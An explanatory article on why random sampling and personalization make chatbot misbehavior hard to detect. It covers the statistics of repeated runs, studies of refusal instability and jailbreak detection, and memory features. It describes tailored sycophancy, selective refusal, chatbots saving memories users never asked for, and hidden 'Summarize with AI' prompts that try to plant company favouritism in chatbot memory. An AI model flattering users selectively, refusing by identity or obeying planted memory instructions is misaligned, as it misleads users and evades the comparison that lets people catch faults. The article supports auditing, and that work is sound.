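# How personalization and random sampling hide misbehavior in deployed AI models

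## Why the same question gets different answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question often get different answers, partly because the software picks each piece of an answer at random from several likely candidates. Answers also differ because the chatbot may have a user's earlier conversations, stated profession or preferred tone, and this *user context* can reach the model along with the question. *Personalization* is any change in the output that user context causes.

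This variation makes faults harder to find. People have long caught bad behavior in software by *cross-user comparison*, in which one user notices a problem and others check whether it happens to them too. With a chatbot, another user who tries the question once and sees no problem cannot conclude that the report was a false alarm, because the fault may appear in only a few answers out of a hundred, or only for people whose context resembles that of the person who complained.

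### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. This drawing is *sampling*. A setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly it favors the most probable tokens. If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ and the temperature is τ, its probability is

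*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the case of a model that has to continue the phrase "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words.

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
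| all | 1.2 | 44% | 59% |
| the | 0.9 | 33% | 32% |
| your | 0.1 | 15% | 7% |
| that | −0.5 | 8% | 2% |

Halving the temperature doubles every score, which widens the gaps between them and makes the most likely word even more likely. If the model draws one word for each of two users at temperature 1, the words match about 33% of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08²). At temperature 0.5, they match about 46% of the time. A different word also affects the rest of the answer, because the model computes every later token from the text already drawn. Usually the two answers differ only in wording. Occasionally, an early draw is between "yes" and "no", and the rest of the answer follows from the word drawn.

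At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the choice isn't random. Jurafsky and Martin note that text produced this way is generic and often repetitive, so in practice chatbots sample tokens at random. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a single number, the *seed*, and the same seed produces the same series of numbers. Ordinary chatbot users don't see or set the seed.

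Even with personalization off, a chat product can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were asked the same questions five times, both in the chat product and through the API, which developers' programs use to send requests to a model. With personalization off, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat product. The lowest agreement was 77.5%, for GPT 5.4 Thinking in the chat product on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Open-ended advice probably varies more, because these questions have short, checkable answers and the measure ignores wording.

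### What can differ between two users

Chance is one of seven reasons two users who type the same words can get different answers. Another is the *model version*. A product can keep the same name through several versions, and companies often update them without telling users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and found that the same API endpoint reversed its behavior between two tests two months apart. Answers collected a few weeks apart may therefore come from different models.

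The provider puts a *hidden system prompt* before the user's words to set out the chatbot's role and rules. The one for Claude Opus 4, which Jurafsky and Martin quote, is 1,700 words long. System prompts affect consistency as well as content. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of system prompts to their API requests, agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the level of the chat products. *User context*, or information about the person asking, is added at about the same point. Most benchmark tests leave it out and use *stateless queries*, which are questions sent without any such information. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that a personalized system has a family of behaviors that keeps changing, so a stateless test can miss the harms that real users encounter.

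*Tools* also add variation, since a chatbot may search the web for one user but not for another. *Routing* determines which servers and which version of the product handle a request. It can depend on the user's subscription or on an A/B test, an experiment in which the provider gives different versions to different groups of users. Finally, *tiny numerical differences* can change answers even at temperature zero, because rounding errors vary with the load on the server, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

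Users, outside auditors (researchers, journalists or regulators who test a product without access to its internals) and providers see very different parts of this.

| What can differ | User | Outside auditor | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The product name | The documented name, but not the exact version | Yes |
| Hidden system prompt | No | Circulating copies, perhaps incomplete or out of date | Yes |
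| User context | Own chats and settings, but not always what the model receives from them | Can blank it or invent it on test accounts | Yes |
| Tools | Often, when the answer shows its sources | Can switch them off in some products | Yes |
| Routing and test groups | No | Indirectly, by rotating accounts | Yes |
| Chance | Only by asking again | By repeating; through some APIs, by setting the temperature | The settings, and the seed if it keeps a record |
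| Numerical differences | No | No | Only with detailed records of how the servers ran |

The auditor's column makes the auditor's position look better than it is, because most of the controls it lists belong to the API. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat product, even though OpenAI documents the endpoint they used as a way to evaluate the chat model. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the chat product showed more harmful behavior. They used only fourteen scenarios per condition, but because the gap changed direction between models, an auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results.

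Developers also have less control than before over how random a model's answers are. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove the temperature setting, which adjusts this randomness, whenever the model reasons before it answers, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Auditors of these models can't reduce the randomness, so they have to average over many runs.

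The model version is somewhat easier to check from outside. The method in *KBF* (2026) sends a set of probe questions and compares the replies with those the named model gives through its API. In tests on coding agents, which give a model long instructions of their own, it correctly accepted the model in all four set-ups. The method does not address the other rows of the table.

### How users find faults together

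Formal testing misses many problems that ordinary users catch. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system and learned only after release that it labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The paper divides users' investigations into four phases: initiation, raising awareness, hypothesizing and testing, and remediation. For chatbots, a slightly finer division helps: a user notices something, suspects a fault and publishes it, then others try to repeat it, and finally the provider investigates.

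In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a wide image of himself and a colleague with darker skin, and the site's automatic preview showed only him. He flipped the image and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that his red tie was the reason, so a further test swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Thousands of people took part, the press reported it, and Twitter promised to rely less on the algorithm. Users could build on each other's tests because the crop depended on the picture, and apparently not on who had posted it or when.

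With a chatbot, every step of that chain can fail. A user may not notice a problem, because they see only one answer, and an answer that is too kind or leaves something out does not look wrong on its own. If it does look wrong, the user can attribute it to chance, ask again, get a sensible answer and let the matter drop. Users who publish the answer usually post a screenshot, which omits the system prompt and the memory behind it, and they may not want strangers to read the private chats that would explain it.

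Random sampling and personalization do the most harm to attempts to reproduce a fault. Other people who ask the same question get new random draws and have their own context, so most of them won't see a rare fault, and none of them may see one tied to a single person's history. By the time the provider looks into the complaint, it may be running another version of the model, and an engineer who asks the question without the user's context may find nothing. The provider is also less likely to investigate a complaint that nobody can reproduce. In 2019, a Twitter user pointed out that the same cropping software had cut off two women's heads and kept two men's. Few others joined in, and Shen and colleagues found that the episode had little effect.

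Shen and colleagues distinguish "instance-based" auditing, where a single case is enough to show a fault, from "comparison-based" auditing, which has to establish a pattern. When Google Photos labeled a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody had to show how often it happened. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw advertisements for arrest records, she had to search for many other names before she could tell whether the system discriminated. Variation between answers mainly weakens comparison-based evidence, and detecting two kinds of chatbot misbehavior depends almost entirely on such evidence.

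### Tailored sycophancy and selective refusal

*Tailored sycophancy* is flattery or agreement adapted to information the model has or infers about a particular user. Suppose a woman has told a chatbot that she quit her job to open a bakery. She pastes in her business plan, in which rent takes half of expected sales, and the chatbot calls it ambitious but workable. When a stranger pastes in the same plan, the chatbot says the business will probably fail because of the rent. The woman is pleased with her answer and has no reason to show it to anyone. If the chatbot had praised the plan to everyone, the first skeptical user to submit it would have seen the problem.

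*Selective refusal* means refusing a request from some users while granting the same request to others. Suppose two tenants ask a chatbot for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. The chatbot writes the letter for one of them. It politely tells the other, whose earlier messages suggest that he is a recent immigrant, that it cannot help with legal matters. Chatbots decline requests often enough that he will probably assume this is a general rule. The term does not imply intent, since training can produce such a pattern by accident.

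### Where adaptation becomes misbehavior

Much personalization is harmless or useful. A cardiologist and a twelve-year-old who ask what a heart attack is should get answers that differ in vocabulary and detail, and a user who writes in Portuguese should get a reply in Portuguese. Personalization becomes misbehavior when user context changes the answer to a factual question or leads the model to withhold help for reasons unrelated to the request.

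It is hard to decide which details about a user are relevant. Deposit law varies by country, so correct answers to two tenants can contradict each other. A nut allergy in the chatbot's memory is a good reason to change a recipe, and a user's age can be a good reason to refuse to give one. But nothing about the immigrant tenant's background is relevant to whether the chatbot can draft a letter.

People disagree about some personalized answers even when they have all the facts. Cha sets aside slurs and overt stereotypes, on which people broadly agree, and looks at an "ambiguous middle ground". One of her examples comes from earlier research, in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users whose names suggested that they were Black and *Little Women* to users with women's names. Cha argues that such guesses turn the preferences of part of a group into a standard for all its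 members, though a defender could call them reasonable guesses at taste. She adds that a user may welcome food suggestions from her own culture and later come to find them reductive. Cha's position paper does not measure how common such disagreements are, but its examples show that a test for misbehavior must look at more than whether two answers differ.

Some changes in level of detail are also disputed, though this seems the safest kind of adaptation. A user who has asked for brevity should get short answers, but a short answer might leave out a warning the user needs, such as that two medicines should not be taken together. A reader who sees only the short answer will not know that the warning is missing.

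## What repeating a question can and cannot show

A natural way to check a report of a bad answer is to ask the chatbot the same question again. Suppose only chance can change the answer, because each attempt uses the same model version and wording in a new chat with no user context. A few repeats still provide little evidence about a fault that appears in only some answers. Telling chance apart from differences between users is even harder, and it starts with the same calculation of how likely a fault is to appear in a given number of repeats.

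### The odds of seeing a rare fault

Let *p* be the probability that a single answer shows the fault. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 5% of the time, one user may get that answer and post it, while a second user who asks three times has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of seeing only safe answers. The second user would have to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer.

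| Share of answers with the fault | Chance that three runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 99.9997% | about 3 million |

For rare faults, the last column is close to three divided by the rate. The same relation shows what a tester can conclude from seeing no faults. If *n* runs are all clean, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of *n* clean runs would be below 5%. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when nobody in a trial has had it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to writing medical reviews, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns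 that zero events do not prove a treatment harmless.

A hundred clean runs are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a fault in up to 3% of answers. For small samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 63% for three clean runs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favors an expression that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three (3/*n*) becomes about 4.6.

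A user who has not complained counts as a clean run in *n* only if they would have noticed the fault and reported it. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. That result is reassuring if 99% of residents answered, and much less so if 10% did. Most chatbot users never answer a comparable survey.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats this as a practical approximation, since answers from the same servers may share temporary conditions. The margins of error may therefore be too narrow, the paper warns. Asking again within the same chat breaks the assumption because the earlier answer becomes part of the prompt.

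### Comparing two rates

Some suspicions concern a difference between two rates. Say a chatbot refuses a request 10% of the time in one wording and 20% of the time in another. One rate is double the other, which sounds easy to detect. The usual approximation for the number of runs each wording needs is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). With refusal rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 196, so a tester needs about 200 runs per wording, or 400 in total, which few users would do by hand. At the same rates but with only 20 runs per wording, the wording with the lower true refusal rate produces at least as many refusals as the other about a quarter of the time. Telling 1% from 2% takes roughly 2,300 runs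 per wording.

### Refusals in small open models

Refusals are convenient to count because a model that refuses a harmful request on one run and grants it on the next has plainly failed once. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models, which anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures with five seeds each, for a total of 20 sampling configurations per request and 70,080 answers across the four models. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

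Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* is the share of the 20 answers that carry the most common label. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, which gives an index of 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, which was true of 6.7% of requests for Gemma 3 and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5, with the other two models in between. The looser *flip rate* counts every request whose label changed at least once.

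| Model | Flip rate over all 20 runs | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The figures for a single temperature are lower than the totals partly because they come from only five runs each, and more runs give an unusual label more chances to appear. Readers therefore learn little from a flip rate unless they know how many runs it is based on.

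At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so the flips in that column have other causes. One is rounding error on the servers. Llama gave exactly the same text on all five runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Another cause is the judge. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for 154 requests, and the judge labeled those texts inconsistently in 9 cases, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests how models handle requests written in code, also reran its tests at temperature zero and found that wording varied much more than the decision to refuse. Only 12% to 58% of answers repeated exactly, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

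Larsen also had two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, label about 35,000 answers from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. Changing only the judge moves the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3% to 32%. Counting only the answers on which both judges agree lowers the flip rate for the two models together from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this also discards some answers that really were borderline. How partial compliance is counted matters even more. Averaged over all four models, the flip rate is 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

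Much of the instability comes from requests about copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 on this topic were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen thinks a likely reason is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor measure of how reliably these models refuse the most dangerous requests.

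For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common of the 20 labels for 92.5% of requests. Three answers raised this to 95.1% and ten to 97.8%, and Larsen recommends at least three runs per request. That advice suits an evaluator who wants to know what a model usually does, but not one looking for exceptions. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, an evaluator who sees three refusals has the usual label right but has missed the harmful answer.

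### Measurements on commercial models

Larsen's results do not establish how often current commercial products flip. The four models tested are far smaller than those products and ran without a system prompt, and Larsen lists larger models as an open question. Some commercial models have been much steadier. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, five times each at temperature 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 matched runs. Two separate versions would be very unlikely to agree so often if either one wavered on many questions.

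Filters may explain part of this stability. Weidener and colleagues also sent the models 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse, and all of the Claude refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's system. If a filter acts on the request alone, random sampling cannot change the outcome. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and four versions of Claude, refused in all 75 runs, but the 95% confidence interval for their compliance rate still extends to 4.9%. The uncertainty is much greater for any single request, which was run only five times. A request that succeeds 10% of the time would still be refused in all five runs with a probability of 59%. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that five runs are too few to describe rare behavior.

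Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found less stability when they asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 Chat, tested through the API at temperature zero, refused in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and in 3 of 20 the following February, and gave a rating in the rest. Claude Opus 4.1, tested on its website, refused all 15 times, but that result is still compatible with it giving a rating in up to 18% of runs. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast never refused, but its ratings in November ranged from 25 to 70.

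These samples also show how easily a trend can appear by chance. Even if GPT-5.1 Chat had not changed, a gap as large as the one between six refusals and three would arise about 45% of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 runs, and Scarso and colleagues conclude that the refusals "eroded". The evidence for this is weak when GPT-5.2 Chat is compared with only the three refusals from the same month, since chance alone would produce such a gap about 23% of the time. It is fairly good when the comparison uses all nine refusals in 40 runs, since chance would produce that gap only about 2% of the time.

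The largest of these measurements concerns suicide. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 30 questions that clinicians had already rated by how risky a direct answer would be. They asked each question 100 times through the API and 100 times in the consumer product, with memory off where possible (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026).

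| Risk of a direct answer | Direct answers in consumer products | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |

Each figure is an average over several questions and five models, so the rate for a particular model and question may be far from 48.4%. One model may answer a question every time while another never does. The 4.6% is also close to the error rate of the automatic classifier, which disagreed with human readers on 11 of 300 answers, although many of those errors may have involved less clear-cut questions. Still, the study would have been much weaker with fewer runs. If every answer had a 4.6% chance of being direct, five runs of a question would produce no direct answers 79% of the time. An earlier study by McBain and colleagues, described in the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*,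 also asked 30 questions 100 times each. The three older chatbots it tested all declined the very-high-risk questions.

Chance can affect an AI agent's behavior at more points, because agents carry out tasks in many steps and an unusual early step can alter everything after it. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, in simulated workplaces where interactions averaged 14.7 turns. Some unsafe outcomes emerged only after several safe steps, so a repeated run that stops early can miss them.

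### Sampling several answers to detect harmful output

A few runs can seem to be enough if each extra run reveals less than the one before. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) tested this on four small models, using requests from JailbreakBench, a test set for attempts to get around a model's safety training (*jailbreaks*). They sampled up to five answers per request and counted an attempt as successful if any answer was harmful. The success rate rose with the number of answers, with most of the increase by the third. Luo and Gowda recommend about three answers as a practical compromise.

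But the curve would flatten in this way even if many rare failures remained, because five attempts are enough to reveal most of the frequent failures but few of the rare ones. A request that draws a harmful answer half the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, while one that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance.

Broadwater ran 90 prompts on GPT-4o and three open models at temperature zero, first three times per prompt and then 100 times. At 100 runs, the share of prompts without a single failure was lower for every model. Estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt and revealed differences between models that had looked alike with fewer runs. Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B 1.3% of the time.

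Rare failures are also harder for software to pick out. Luo and Gowda trained a simple detector on the words in each answer and compared its performance on distilgpt2, an old model with little safety training, and on a version of Gemma, which produced harmful output in about 2% of cases. The detector ranked harmful answers above harmless ones about equally well for both models, scoring 0.70 for distilgpt2 and 0.67 for Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5. However, its average precision, which reflects how many flagged answers are really harmful, was 0.180 for distilgpt2 and only 0.051 for Gemma.

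Simple arithmetic accounts for much of that drop. A better detector might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. About 27% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of answers were harmful, but fewer than 2% would be correct if only 0.1% were harmful. Luo and Gowda call this an "alignment paradox", because a safer model gives a detector fewer harmful answers to find. The arithmetic does not depend on their evidence, which is limited because the Gemma test contained only four harmful outputs and used simple rules, rather than people, to classify answers as harmful.

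More runs also mean more false alarms. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless answers as failures, it will flag at least one answer in a batch of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time.

### Dismissing real faults and seeing false ones

Users who compare answers can make two opposite errors. One is to dismiss a real fault because it did not recur. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, three attempts will all be clean 86% of the time, compared with 100% if there is no fault, so three clean attempts are only weak evidence against it. Someone who at first thought the report as likely to be true as false should still give it a 46% chance of being true after three clean attempts, and about 5% after 59.

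The opposite error is to mistake chance for a pattern, and selective posting makes this more likely. Suppose a chatbot randomly refuses 10% of requests for complaint letters, and a rumor spreads that it sides with landlords against tenants. A thousand people test the rumor by each requesting one letter on behalf of a landlord and one on behalf of a tenant. About 90 get only the landlord's letter, about 90 get only the tenant's, and the remaining 820 see no difference. The people whose results fit the rumor post screenshots, and hardly anyone else does. A newcomer then finds about 90 genuine screenshots that all suggest a bias toward landlords, although the chatbot treats both sides alike. Another thousand testers would add about 90 more and strengthen the false impression.

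The same bias can arise in one person's tests. If a fault appears in 5% of responses, a user who keeps asking until it appears has a 64% chance of seeing it within 20 attempts. A screenshot of only the last attempt then makes the fault look like the normal response. Similarly, someone who tests 20 unrelated suspicions at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if none of them is true. Users can avoid much of this bias by deciding the number of attempts beforehand and publishing all the results.

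Each error also makes the other more likely. People who have seen several screenshots turn out to be false alarms have good reason to doubt the next one, which may show a real fault.

### One answer in a million

The expected number of failures is the number of answers multiplied by the failure rate, so a widely used model regularly produces even very rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. At a billion answers a day, a one-in-a-million failure occurs about 1,000 times daily. A test of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of producing it at least once.

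Each of those thousand users received a faulty answer that other people almost certainly cannot reproduce. A skeptic who asks the same question 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault, and will probably conclude that the user misread the answer or made it up. The users are unlikely to support one another's accounts because they are strangers who mostly asked about different things, and some of them never realized that anything was wrong. To confirm even one case, the provider may have to repeat the same random draws.

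Whether a story is truly unrepeatable depends on how the risk is spread over different questions. Jones and colleagues give each query its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows the behavior. The probability of at least one failure in *n* queries is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

which becomes the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. An average rate of one in a million could mean that every question carries the same tiny risk. It could also mean that one question in a million triggers the fault every time, in which case anyone who has the exact wording can reproduce it at once. Jones and colleagues found that a few queries with high probabilities often account for much of the risk, so a user who sees something strange should save the exact prompt.

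This concentration also helps developers estimate the risk of failures they have not yet seen. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each query in a modest test set, take the ten highest, fit a line that relates them to the number of queries, and extend it to the scale of deployment. They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they predicted the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those users will send, and because it relies on only ten points, an unusual test set can skew the forecast.

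## How much answers change from user to user

User context can make a fault appear in half of one person's answers and in none of another's. How often this happens depends on what context the products add about each user and how strongly it affects the answers. Measuring this requires separating the effect of that context from chance.

### How user context reaches the model

The model behind a chatbot normally has the same parameters for every user and keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anything the chatbot seems to remember is text the provider stores elsewhere and copies into the request. A stored sentence about the user can therefore change the probabilities of the next tokens, just as a sentence in the question can.

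Suppose the woman who quit her job to open a bakery pastes her business plan into a new chat. Information about her can reach the model by five routes. One is *custom instructions*, where she may have described who she is and how the chatbot should respond, for instance that it should be encouraging. Another is *saved memories*, short notes such as "User has quit her job to open a bakery". The model writes these notes during a chat by calling a tool, as it would to search the web, and the software adds them to later requests.

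With *retrieval from past chats*, software searches her earlier conversations for passages related to the new question and adds what it finds, perhaps a discussion of oven prices. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude searches past chats in this way, and the user can see in the chat that a search took place.

*Inferred traits* come from a background process that reads many chats and writes a summary of the user. The summary can include things the baker never asked the chatbot to remember, such as that she worries about money. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes one such process, which the company introduced in April 2025 and rebuilt in June 2026. The new version also updates its notes over time. For example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say, after the trip, that the user went there. A user who repeats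 a question a month later may therefore send different context without changing anything.

*Linked accounts* let the chatbot draw on other services, so an email from the baker's landlord could affect the reply to her business plan.

Context can differ even between two requests sent on the same day. ChatGPT searches a user's history for context only when it is likely to help, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It may also use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to word a web search, so two users can get answers based on different web pages.

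OpenAI illustrates the effect with a question about which equipment a diver needs for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what is compatible. With memory, it names a particular flash trigger for the user's Sony camera and underwater housing. The second answer is more useful, but if it named the wrong trigger, other people who asked the same question would not see the mistake.

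Outsiders can also try to add to the memory a chatbot keeps for a user. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed chatbots to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If an attempt succeeds, the people who clicked the button get biased recommendations.

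### What the main products do in late 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry information from one chat to the next, but they differ in what they use and what they show.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context that can reach the model | Custom instructions, saved memories, past chats, stored files, connected apps such as Gmail | Memories saved by topic, project memory, past chats (search on paid plans only) | User's instructions, past chats, connected Google apps such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube |
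| What the user can inspect | A summary, and a list of sources under some answers | Every saved topic, and links to the past chats used | For some users, a summary sorted by category |
| How to run one chat without it | Choose an unpersonalized temporary chat | Turn memory off before the first message | Turn off Personal Intelligence, Google's name for these features |

Many users have these features without having chosen them. Claude's memory is on by default on individual plans, and Claude saves details during a chat, so the next chat can use them. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* states that Gemini's use of past chats is also on by default. This feature reached free users in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Users choose whether to connect other Google apps. Google's *Make the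 switch* announced that they can also import memories and whole chat histories from competing chatbots into Gemini, so context collected by one company can affect another company's answers.

Search engines now use such context too. In November 2026, Google began connecting AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, to Google Wallet. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that Google Drive and Gemini are to follow.

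Anthropic keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in, and Claude does not save immigration status even on request. Such a rule would only partly help the immigrant tenant who asked for a letter about his deposit, because other saved details, such as the people and places in his life, could still suggest that he had moved recently.

Users often cannot tell which context affected an answer. OpenAI warns that its memory summary leaves out some details and that the sources under an answer may not show every factor. It can also be unclear who has a feature. According to Google's help page, Gemini's new memory summary was available only to paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found that it worked in a browser on a free account outside the country, though it was missing from the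 mobile app.

An auditor can switch personalization off to get a stateless query, but this may not remove all the context. OpenAI says that it still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. If an auditor compares answers to a question about suicide with personalization on and off, some context may therefore remain in both. Deleting memories may also fail to remove them. CJR cites tests from July 2025 by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which chatbots sometimes brought up memories that the user had deleted.

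### Who decides what goes into memory

The best evidence on saved memories comes from people who gave researchers their own ChatGPT records, a method called *data donation*. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their records under European data protection law. Sixty-five had at least one memory entry. The records held 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations. Those conversations contained 22,971 prompts, so about 9% of the prompts led to a change in memory.

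Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked for a change. ChatGPT created the other 96% on its own. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the user's message for expressions such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". This search could miss requests phrased differently and wrongly count messages that used "remember" in passing, so the true share may differ somewhat from 96%. But it would have to miss hundreds of requests to change the conclusion.

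A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found nearly the same share in other countries. It examined the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classified over 95% of entries as automatic, even though its search included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings.

These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A plain statement like "I'm a vegetarian" might also have been a strong enough cue, but users did not tell ChatGPT to save most of what it stored about them.

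About 52% of the memory entries contained psychological information, such as a goal, a belief or an emotion. In one example, ChatGPT recorded that a user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. A note like that could make later career advice more cautious, and the user might never connect the two. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labeled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on the two categories of personal data.

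Dash and colleagues judged that 16% of entries were not directly grounded in what the user had said. Zaman and Hoque found a related problem with health information, where ChatGPT's memory recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. A user who once mentioned trouble sleeping might then get answers meant for someone with insomnia.

Both studies describe the list of saved entries. OpenAI has since added its background summaries, which depend even less on explicit requests, so users probably have less direct control over their context now than when the studies collected their data.

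### A field study with 800 users

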